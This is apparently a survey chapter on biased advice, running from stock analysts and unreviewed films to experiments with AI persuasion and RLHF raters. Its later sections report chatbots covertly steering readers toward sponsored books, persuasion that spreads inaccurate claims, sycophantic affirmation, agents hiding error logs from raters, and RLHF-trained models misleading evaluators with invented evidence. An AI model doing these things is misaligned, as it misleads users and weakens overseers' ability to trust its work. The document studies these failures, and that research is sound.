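*Analyze this* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2006) describes another study with similar results, based on more than 50,000 reports by 2,794 analysts from 1993 to 1999. Traders making smaller and larger trades both reacted to the reports, but those making larger trades tended to profit more. The study is useful support, although its data come from much the same years as the previous study's.

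### What changed small traders' behaviour

Small traders took ratings literally in every year from 1994 to 2001, with no clear trend. A series of scandals followed, including the revelation that the Merrill Lynch analyst Henry Blodget had privately called shares "crap" after recommending them in public. In May 2002, when Merrill Lynch reached an initial settlement with the state of New York, small traders began to sell after "hold" ratings and to buy on "buy" ratings from independent firms.

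Malmendier and Shanthikumar conclude that small investors learned about analysts' bias from vivid evidence of wrongdoing, after failing to learn about it from the available information on conflicts of interest. That seems plausible, but the later period lasted only eight months, and share prices were falling, which may have made investors trust analysts less regardless of the wrongdoing.

There is no sign that competition between analysts reduced the bias in affiliated analysts' ratings. In the laboratory, an unbiased second opinion helped people discount conflicted advice. But when more analysts covered a share, affiliated analysts' ratings exceeded the average rating by a wider margin. Widely covered companies differ from others in many ways, so competition may not have caused the extra bias.

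### Films that critics did not see

Film studios usually show their films to critics early enough for reviews to appear by opening day. A *cold opening* is a release without such a screening. Since studios have little reason to hide a good film, audiences should take the absence of reviews as a bad sign.

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, tested whether moviegoers correct for a biased sender. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013) extends the analysis to 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theatres between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 163 opened cold, meaning that critics' reviews became available only after release. The average critic rating of these 163 films was around the 21st percentile.

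The researchers compared the revenue of cold-opened films with that of reviewed films that critics rated just as poorly, adjusting for advertising, budget, stars, genre, number of theatres and other factors. If audiences interpreted missing reviews correctly, cold-opened films should have earned no more on average than similar reviewed films. By the researchers' estimates, they earned about 23 percent more on the opening weekend and 34 percent more in total. When the researchers instead matched cold-opened films with others that studios seemed equally likely to withhold, the estimated premium was 35 to 55 percent.

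The premium came mostly from the later years. On the opening weekend it was about 6 percent in 2000–2005, a difference that could easily be chance, and 35 percent in 2006–2009.

In theory, disclosure costs and uncertainty about quality can stop unraveling, but neither explains much here. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* points out that screenings for critics cost thousands of dollars, while the median film in its sample cost $35 million to make. Studios also know roughly how good their films are, because they nearly always hold test screenings.

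Cold-opened films with unusually large marketing budgets had a smaller premium. This suggests that the premium didn't come from something else that attracted audiences, such as an unusually good trailer, because studios should have promoted films with that advantage heavily. The premium was also about the same when the researchers measured quality by viewers' ratings instead of critics', so it doesn't simply reflect critics' dislike of films that the public enjoys.

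Two other findings suggest that audiences had mistaken beliefs. Viewers rated cold-opened films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewed films of comparable quality, as would happen if some viewers had hoped for something better. The premium was also smaller abroad, particularly in Mexico, where films tended to open later, after American reviews were available.

Brown and colleagues nevertheless caution that they have not shown that withholding reviews raises revenue. Studios chose which films to withhold from critics, and none of those films was very good. A film that critics loved would probably have earned less without its reviews.

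We also can't tell from the data whether audiences noticed that the reviews were missing. A moviegoer who doesn't notice this behaves just like one who notices but draws no conclusion from it. The difference matters for policy because a notice saying "not shown to critics" might help the first person, while the second already knows this and would still need to work out what it means.

### How many steps moviegoers take

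Brown and colleagues use a *cognitive hierarchy* model to estimate how many steps of reasoning audiences take. It resembles level-k reasoning, but each person assumes that others are a mixture of people who take fewer steps. A moviegoer who takes no steps assumes that a cold-opened film is average, at the 50th percentile. One who takes a single step realises that studios would hide every below-average film from moviegoers who take none, so the average hidden film is at the 25th percentile. A second step lowers the estimate to about the 17th.

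The cursedness figures below are calculated from the paper's estimates in the same way as for the laboratory disclosure game.

| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of films opened cold | 6% | 18% |
| True average percentile of these films | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| Percentile that audiences assumed | 25.3 | 50.0 |
| Implied cursedness | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Average steps taken by audiences | 1.6 | 0 |
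| Average steps taken by studios | 100 | 5.0 |

The cursedness of 0.32 is close to the 0.40 that Jin and colleagues' data imply for receivers without feedback. But this may be a coincidence, because the estimate of 1.6 steps has a standard error of almost 10. The estimate of zero steps in the later period is the lowest the model allows.

The equilibrium model, in which audiences assume that any cold-opened film is of the worst possible quality, fits the data nearly as well overall, but it wrongly predicts that these films will earn 7 to 10 percent less than similar reviewed films. A version in which audiences know the true average quality of cold-opened films fits much worse.

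In the laboratory, senders predicted receivers' guesses almost exactly, but studios seem to have thought audiences were cleverer than they were and withheld fewer films than would have been profitable. The estimate of 100 steps, the most the model allows, means that studios acted almost as though audiences were fully rational. Cold openings became much more common later in the decade, perhaps because studios noticed that such films often did well.

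Audiences didn't seem to learn from experience. Brown and colleagues suggest that new, naive viewers kept replacing experienced ones, since people aged 12 to 24 buy about a third of tickets, but they call this speculation. Moviegoers also get poorer feedback than laboratory participants, because they learn that a film was bad but may never connect this with the missing reviews.

### Food labels, hygiene grades and business-school rankings

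Jin and colleagues cite studies showing that voluntary disclosure is also incomplete for groceries, restaurants and universities. They warn that the role of consumers' inferences is hard to isolate in these markets because many things can prevent disclosure.

Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after an American law made nutrition labels mandatory in 1994. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, but most of the fattier ones did not. Once all dressings had labels, those with the most fat lost market share.

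This shows that shoppers learned something new from the labels, but they may not have been credulous before. Suppose three unlabelled dressings contain 12, 14 and 16 grams of fat per serving, while the average for all dressings is 9 grams. A rational shopper who knows which dressings tend to lack labels assumes that each of the three contains 14 grams. When labels appear, this shopper buys less of the fattest dressing and more of the one with 12 grams. A credulous shopper, who had assumed 9 grams, finds that all three are worse than expected. A fall in the sales of the previously unlabelled dressings as a group would therefore be better evidence of credulity than a fall for the fattest alone. Even a fall for the group could have another cause, since the new labels may have led people to think about fat for the first time.

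It is less clear what customers should conclude when a restaurant doesn't disclose its hygiene grade. Bederson and co-authors (2018) studied Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to disclose their grades. Only 58 percent of inspections led to a published grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, but among those with an A, the cleanest disclosed less often than those that barely earned it. The researchers think the best restaurants were *countersignalling*, or showing confidence by not bothering to advertise their quality.

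If some of the cleanest restaurants don't post their grades, a diner who isn't alarmed by a missing grade is less mistaken than the unraveling argument implies. Other diners may not know that the grades exist, so they would infer nothing from a missing one. The disclosure records cover only what restaurants did, so they don't show what diners believed.

Luca and Smith (2015) found a similar pattern on the websites of 240 MBA programmes. The top schools were the least likely to display their rankings, and those in the middle were the most likely. Many schools also publicised only the rankings in which they had done well. But applicants can look up published rankings, so a school that leaves one off its website may inconvenience them without giving them a false belief.

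Jin and colleagues list further reasons a firm might stay silent even if buyers aren't naive. It may avoid finding out how good its product is so that nobody can ask it to disclose what it found. It may also withhold good news now because disclosing it would make later silence about bad news harder to explain.

Buyers may not learn much from experience in these markets either, since even someone who eats out every week seldom finds out whether the kitchen was clean.

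## Experiments in which an AI tries to persuade people

Researchers can change an AI sender's bias while holding almost everything else about the sender fixed, because they can instruct the same model to pursue different motives. They can also record every word it sends. With human senders, bias is harder to isolate. For example, nobody can say exactly how much a stock analyst's rating is influenced by the bank that employs the analyst.

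### A chatbot with books to promote

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or the reader's tastes.

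One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other groups talked to a chatbot, which searched the catalogue and retrieved five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In one of these groups, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the rest, it was told to steer the reader towards the sponsored book. Each chatbot ran on one of five models from different developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

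Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
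| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34 points.

The theory of rational receivers predicts that a warning should undo most of this effect. Readers who know that the chatbot will praise certain books regardless of merit should ignore the praise, and the share choosing a sponsored book should fall to between 20 and 27 percent. It fell by only 5.7 points, which could easily be chance. But the margin of error runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the warning may have undone as much as 44 percent of the effect, or none of it. The warned and unwarned groups also took part in separate studies about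 two weeks apart, which weakens the comparison slightly.

In the coin-jar and house-price experiments, human advisers exaggerated more after a disclosure, which made it hard to isolate the receivers' response. The models in this experiment used nearly the same tactics with and without the labels, apart from occasionally presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality. The small drop therefore mostly reflects how readers responded to the labels.

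Salvi and colleagues also classified the tactics in the transcripts. The persuading chatbot used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. Demonstrably false praise was rare. The chatbot also added caveats or warnings to the other books more often (a difference of 55 points), and more often gave them only a flat, cursory description (42 points). These last two tactics were better predictors of a sponsored choice than any kind of praise. The models adapted their tactics to each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

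If they did, that would help explain why labels are a weak remedy. Suppose five books all deserve a 7 out of 10, and the chatbot makes the sponsored one sound like an 8 and the others like 6s. A reader who sees the label and subtracts the full point of exaggeration is still comparing a 7 with four 6s, and picks the sponsored book. To correct fully, the reader would also have to add a point to each unlabeled book.

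When told to conceal its intent, the chatbot tailored its praise to the reader less often, described the other books more fully, and persuaded fewer people. Readers still chose sponsored books about 14 percentage points more often than with the neutral chatbot, and they were not significantly more likely to notice any bias. A company worried about its reputation might well accept persuading fewer people in order to hide its motive.

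### Is a sponsored choice a mistake?

The usual measures of a receiver's error don't work well here, because nobody knows which book each reader would have enjoyed most. The chatbot retrieved the books that best matched the reader's request, so the alternatives may have been close substitutes, and readers might have been easy to steer because they had little to lose.

At the end, participants chose between keeping the book and taking $1 in cash, which is the closest the experiment comes to measuring loss. The average book cost $7.40, yet only 38 percent of the group with the persuading chatbot kept theirs, compared with 30 percent for the neutral chatbot and 33 percent for the search page. None of the differences between groups is significant. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot produced genuine conviction rather than superficial compliance. That may be so, but a dishonest car seller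 can also genuinely convince a buyer.

Participants' choices after they learned the truth are more informative. The researchers told everyone which books the system had promoted and offered the choice again. In the group with the persuading chatbot, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them (17 percent) now took the dollar. In the search group, 10 of about 133 did. These counts include people whose book was not sponsored. If all 26 had held sponsored books, and sponsored books were as common among people who had kept their book as in the whole group, about 28 percent of those who had kept a sponsored book would have changed their minds, still a minority.

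This suggests that many sponsored choices did readers no harm they could recognise. It isn't proof, because participants had learned about the chatbot's motive but still hadn't read the book, and some probably repeated their earlier decision just to be consistent. More than 60 percent had initially preferred a dollar to their book, and the second choice is weak evidence of whether the chatbot misled them.

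Some readers may also have had good reasons to follow a labelled recommendation. The chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were over 60 words longer than those of other books, and an unsure reader might sensibly prefer the book they know more about. Outside the experiment, publishers may also have more reason to promote books that readers will like. We therefore can't assume that everyone in the 55.5 percent who chose a sponsored book after a warning under-corrected. The experiment shows a large influence on choices and, at most, a small loss to the people choosing. The same influence over a mortgage or a medical treatment could do far more harm, but Salvi and colleagues tested only e-books, in a single session, and participants didn't spend their own money.

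### Changing political opinions

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong either, but fact-checkers can at least assess the claims that a persuader makes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) assessed such claims in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and which of eight strategies to use. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

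Compared with a control group, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's position in the average condition. The most effective strategy, presenting facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

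The researchers used another model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. They checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62 percent of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other strategies.

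| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. A participant in the most persuasive conditions heard roughly seven times as many inaccurate claims as one in the average condition.

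The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce twenty claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

It is hard to say how far a rational listener should have moved. Most of the claims were true, and some were presumably new to the participant, so some change of opinion was reasonable. But the model would have argued just as readily for the other side if instructed to. A long list of supporting claims is therefore weak evidence that a position is right, just as favourable test results are weak evidence for a drug if the company chose which tests to publish. A listener who knows this should ask whether the claims are stronger than those a skilled advocate could find for any position. The observed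 pattern suggests that many people give the number of claims more weight than they should, but a longer list is also more likely to contain an argument that a particular person finds convincing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, some of whom competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders included elite debaters, among them four world champions. These debaters chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

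| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's lead came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

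Listeners barely noticed when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People detect falsehoods much better in news headlines, but they judge headlines one at a time. Someone who receives 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes has little chance to examine each one.

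Most of the effect on opinion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation with an AI may therefore leave few lasting errors, but it could still affect how someone votes or whether they sign a contract the next day.

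### Labels and warnings

A common proposal is to tell people when a message comes from an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes mixed results from earlier tests. In one experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought less of the source but were just as willing to use the advice. In another, people found the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human.

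*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI-written messages about public policies shifted readers' views by 9.74 points on average. Among participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human as the author, 94.6 percent believed it. The labels did not significantly affect how much participants changed their views, how accurate they judged the message to be or how willing they were to share it.

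This result is weak evidence of credulity, because readers who learn that an AI wrote a message don't learn the motive behind it. They can't tell from the label whether the message exaggerates, or in which direction, so a rational reader with no particular view about the honesty of AI would ignore the label too.

Telling people what the AI is trying to do seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with three groups, based on the procedures of the 2025 political trials. One group saw no label. Another saw the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a reminder that they were talking to a chatbot. The third saw a prominent notice that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and would use facts, evidence and expert opinions to do so. A banner repeated the main point during the chat, and disclosing the intent to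 persuade in this way made the chatbot less persuasive.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar finding from two studies with 3,208 participants. It tested a general warning that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively. The second study also tested a warning that stated which side the model would argue for. The general warning is more practical, since a school or newspaper could give it without knowing anything about a particular chatbot.

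These findings don't necessarily conflict with the book experiment. The reduction there was in the same direction, and with about 400 people in each group, Salvi and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. The notices also differ, because a "Sponsored" label describes a product, while a statement that the chatbot wants to change your mind applies to everything it says. People who become suspicious can also usually fall back on a view they already have of a political issue, whereas readers choosing among unfamiliar books had little to go on except the chatbot's descriptions.

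A warning can reduce persuasion without making people's beliefs more accurate. If four fifths of a model's claims are accurate, a listener who dismisses them all rejects mostly true information. A general warning could also make people distrust unbiased assistants. To test for these effects, an experiment would have to give the same warning to people talking to a biased AI and to people talking to an unbiased one, then score both groups against a known answer.

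### Advice from an AI with nothing to sell

People can rely too much on an AI even when it has no motive to mislead. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that people seldom write about online, and used a model that got them wrong almost every time.

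In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often participants declined.

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| 1b, prepared AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
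| 2, with questions about confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In experiment 2, access to the AI cut the rate of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent when no money was at stake, while participants' average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. When money was at stake, participants consulted the AI somewhat less often, and those with access to it answered correctly 17 percent of the time. That was still below the 28 percent for people with no AI and no money at stake.

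Sensible delegation could still help explain these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had to decide whether to trust the AI before knowing the right answer, and anyone who usually gets good answers from chatbots had reason to expect them here. Three more advanced models that the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. The more worrying finding is that people almost stopped saying "I don't know" on questions about obscure details, where some doubt about the AI's answer would have been reasonable.

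These participants seem far less stubborn than people in experiments on ordinary advice, perhaps because they had no estimate of their own for many of the film questions.

However, trusting an AI adviser doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

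People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. The study can't rule out a modest effect, because the £4.60 gap between the AI group and the group without advice had a margin of error of nearly £6 either way.

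The null result is weak evidence about AI persuasion, because the AI had no instructions to persuade anyone. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it seems to have adapted to what the user already wanted. It affirmed the user's plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers.

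An AI instructed to raise money was much more effective in Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. The sums and the charities differ between the experiments, but the contrast suggests that the sender's goal matters more than how much people trust the sender.

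Maier and colleagues also found that the more participants thought their adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they tended to rate it, whether it was a human or an AI. If agreement makes people less wary, a flattering assistant could be harder to discount than one that argues openly for a position.

### Unknown motives, little feedback and changing senders

To correct for an AI's bias, a receiver has to know what the AI is trying to achieve. In the book experiment, the neutral and persuading chatbots ran on the same five models, had the same interface and differed only in their hidden instructions. A reader who knew a model well therefore could not have used that knowledge to tell whether a chatbot was neutral or trying to persuade.

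Suppose that one in five shopping assistants is instructed to promote a book chosen at random from five, while the rest honestly recommend the best one. A user who can't tell them apart should follow the recommendation, because it is the best book 84 percent of the time (80 percent from honest assistants, plus 4 percent from promoting ones that happen to pick it). This user's beliefs are correct on average, but users who meet a promoting assistant still get the wrong book four times in five. Some of the trust that looks naive in an experiment, where every assistant in a group is biased, may be a habit that usually helps people in ordinary life. It would stop helping if promotion became common and users didn't notice.

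They could learn this from feedback, as the receivers in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game did, though those receivers needed dozens of rounds to learn what silence meant. But a reader may find out that a recommended book is dull without finding out that the chatbot passed over a better one. Someone who changes their mind about a tax policy after talking to an AI may never learn whether the change was justified.

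Senders can get far more feedback than this. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would shift a person's opinion. They had the persuading AI draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points for openly available models and about 0.6 points for models their developers had already trained extensively. The gains were modest, but the sender had learned from tens of thousands of conversations, while each listener had taken part in only one or two.

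People can partly rely on a sender's reputation instead of personal experience. Investors, for example, could have learned which brokerage firms never helped companies issue securities. An AI company also has a reputation to lose. After the debriefing in the book experiment, participants in every chatbot group became significantly less likely to keep their book, even where the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, whereas the search group hardly changed. But the risk to its reputation can deter a company from steering users only if they find out, and most participants didn't notice the steering without a debriefing.

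A reputation is also useful only while the sender stays the same. In the 2025 political trials, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, but the newer version's share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Someone who had learned in autumn 2024 how much to trust GPT-4o would have trusted it too much by spring 2025.

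## Human raters whose judgements train an AI

An AI's habits change from version to version partly because developers train it on people's judgements of its answers. In RLHF, a separate model learns to predict these judgements, and training adjusts the AI to raise the predicted score. Unlike a car buyer, who loses money once by believing a false claim, a rater who believes one makes the system slightly more likely to produce similar claims in future.

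Training fits the system to how its raters actually judge. If the system overstates by two points and raters subtract only one, its answer scores one point too high, and training favours overstatement. The system does not have to model its raters for this to happen, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

In Cai and Wang's game, receivers lost money mostly because they reacted so differently to the same message, and only a little because their average guess was too high. A model trained to predict thousands of raters' verdicts largely averages out such disagreement, but it keeps the errors that raters share. An average bias that lost laboratory receivers very little money could therefore matter a great deal when raters' judgements train an AI.

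### What the rater doesn't see

Raters easily make the same mistake when they all see only part of what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early case in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because they thought the hand had grasped it.

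Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a formal model. The AI does something, and the rater sees a record of it, such as a log file, that several different courses of events could have produced. The rater assigns a probability to each of them and scores the record accordingly:

score = sum of (believed probability × true value) over everything that could have happened

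Raters in this model know what they want and are wrong only about what happened. They sometimes pick the lower-scoring of two records, but training can still recover the scores from enough comparisons. It then favours the behaviour whose records look best on average.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can now stop or try to install a second program. Success adds 10 points, failure subtracts 5, and the two are equally likely. The agent can also run the installation with a command that discards error messages. A hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a visible one.

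The log shows every success. After a hidden failure, it shows nothing further, just as it would if the agent had stopped. If a rater who sees such a log thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it hides a failure, the log scores ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1 = −2, which is higher than the −4 for a failure the rater can see.

| What the agent does next | True average value | Rater's average score |
|---|---|---|
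| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore produces an agent that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent scores higher than the best behaviour would and the rater overestimates the agent more than they would overestimate the best behaviour. Here the rater overestimates the agent by 1.5 points on average.

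Like receivers in the disclosure game, the rater is not suspicious enough of silence. If the agent always tries the installation and always hides errors, a silent log occurs only when the installation fails, so the rater should be certain that it failed. The agent would no longer benefit from hiding errors if the rater put the probability of failure above five in six, but the rater puts it at only 50 percent.

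More suspicion can also backfire. Suppose the installation has only a 10 percent chance of success, so the agent should stop, and the rater is 90 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point but scores −4.4, because it leaves a silent log. Trying openly is worth −2.5 and scores the same, slightly better than trying and hiding errors, which scores about −2.9. Training therefore produces an agent that openly attempts the installation when it should stop.

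Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the AI does something worse in order to reduce the rater's underestimates. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if training on such ratings leads to behaviour that isn't the best available, at least one of these two problems must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record. The average score equals the true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. So if the trained behaviour scores higher than the best behaviour but has a lower true value, its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

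### How training can spoil a good guess

In another of their examples, the agent can install a program whose normal log mentions only errors, so a silent log means either that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. Success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, and the two are equally likely. The agent can also produce a detailed log that proves success, but the user loses 1 point by reading it.

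| What the agent does | True average value | Score if the rater is 90% sure that silence means success | Score if the rater is 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with the normal log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting rater trains an agent to do nothing, and the suspicious one trains it to produce needless detail.

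The trusting rater's belief may have been sensible at first. If the agent always tried to install the program, silence would always mean success, and 90 percent would be close to right. Training on that belief produces an agent that never tries, which makes the belief almost entirely wrong. In the model, raters don't notice the change.

Lang and colleagues point out that if raters updated by Bayes' rule and knew exactly how the AI behaved, the average score they gave any behaviour would equal its true value. The same property keeps the judge's average belief in guilt at 30 percent however the prosecutor designs the test. But Lang and colleagues consider such raters unrealistic, and the laboratory evidence supports them. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' game learned to interpret silence only slowly, even though they got feedback and nobody was retraining the senders on the receivers' mistakes.

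In some cases, no way of scoring the records would lead training to the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues give an example in which two outcomes look identical to the rater. Such a rater needs to see more, because thinking harder about the same records won't help.

### Correcting the ratings afterwards

A developer could try to correct for raters' mistakes instead of improving the raters. If the developer knows what a rater believed had happened, it can treat the verdict as a judgement of that event instead of the real one. Approval of the robot hand would then count as evidence that the rater likes grasped balls, not as a reason to hold the hand in front of the ball. In Pan and colleagues' model, the sender learned how the receiver updates its beliefs and used this to persuade it. The developer would use similar knowledge to undo the receiver's error.

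Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the two installation examples. Ordinary training missed the best behaviour in all four, while training that allowed for the raters' beliefs found it in three, once by luck. It failed in the first example, where the installation had an even chance of success. In that example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the ratings can't show what the rater thinks of each case separately.

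Real people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré assume that raters think in terms of features. A rater judges how strongly each feature is present and adds up how much they like or dislike each one. For illustration, suppose a rater gives computer code 2 points if it works and takes off 4 if it has a security flaw:

| Code that works | What the rater believes | Rater's score | Correct score |
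|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | No flaw | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden flaw | No flaw | 2 | −2 |
| Obvious flaw | Flaw | −2 | −2 |

From the first two programs alone, the developer would learn nothing about the rater's attitude to flaws, because the rater didn't think either had one. A system that rewarded flaws would fit these ratings as well as one that penalised them. From the third program, the developer learns that the rater deducts 4 points for a flaw, and can correct the second score to −2. The developer can therefore correct for many missed flaws, provided there are enough other examples to show how much every relevant feature matters to the rater.

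However, the developer must know that the second program has a flaw and that the rater missed it. This knowledge is hardest to get for the tasks where people most need help. Lang and Forré suggest obtaining it from the internal representations of large AI models, but their proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments. Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, if accurate beliefs would have left no ambiguity. How accurately anyone could model real raters is an open question.

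### Raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model received this kind of training. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how large it is in current models.

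In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students by their own account, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

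Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model. One learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on similar judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
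| Questions, trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were barely more correct than before. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time on a choice between two options, so they would have done better by guessing at random. Similarly, Cai and Wang's receivers would have earned more by ignoring the sender.

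The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. After training, the question-answering model cherry-picked or invented evidence and made arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

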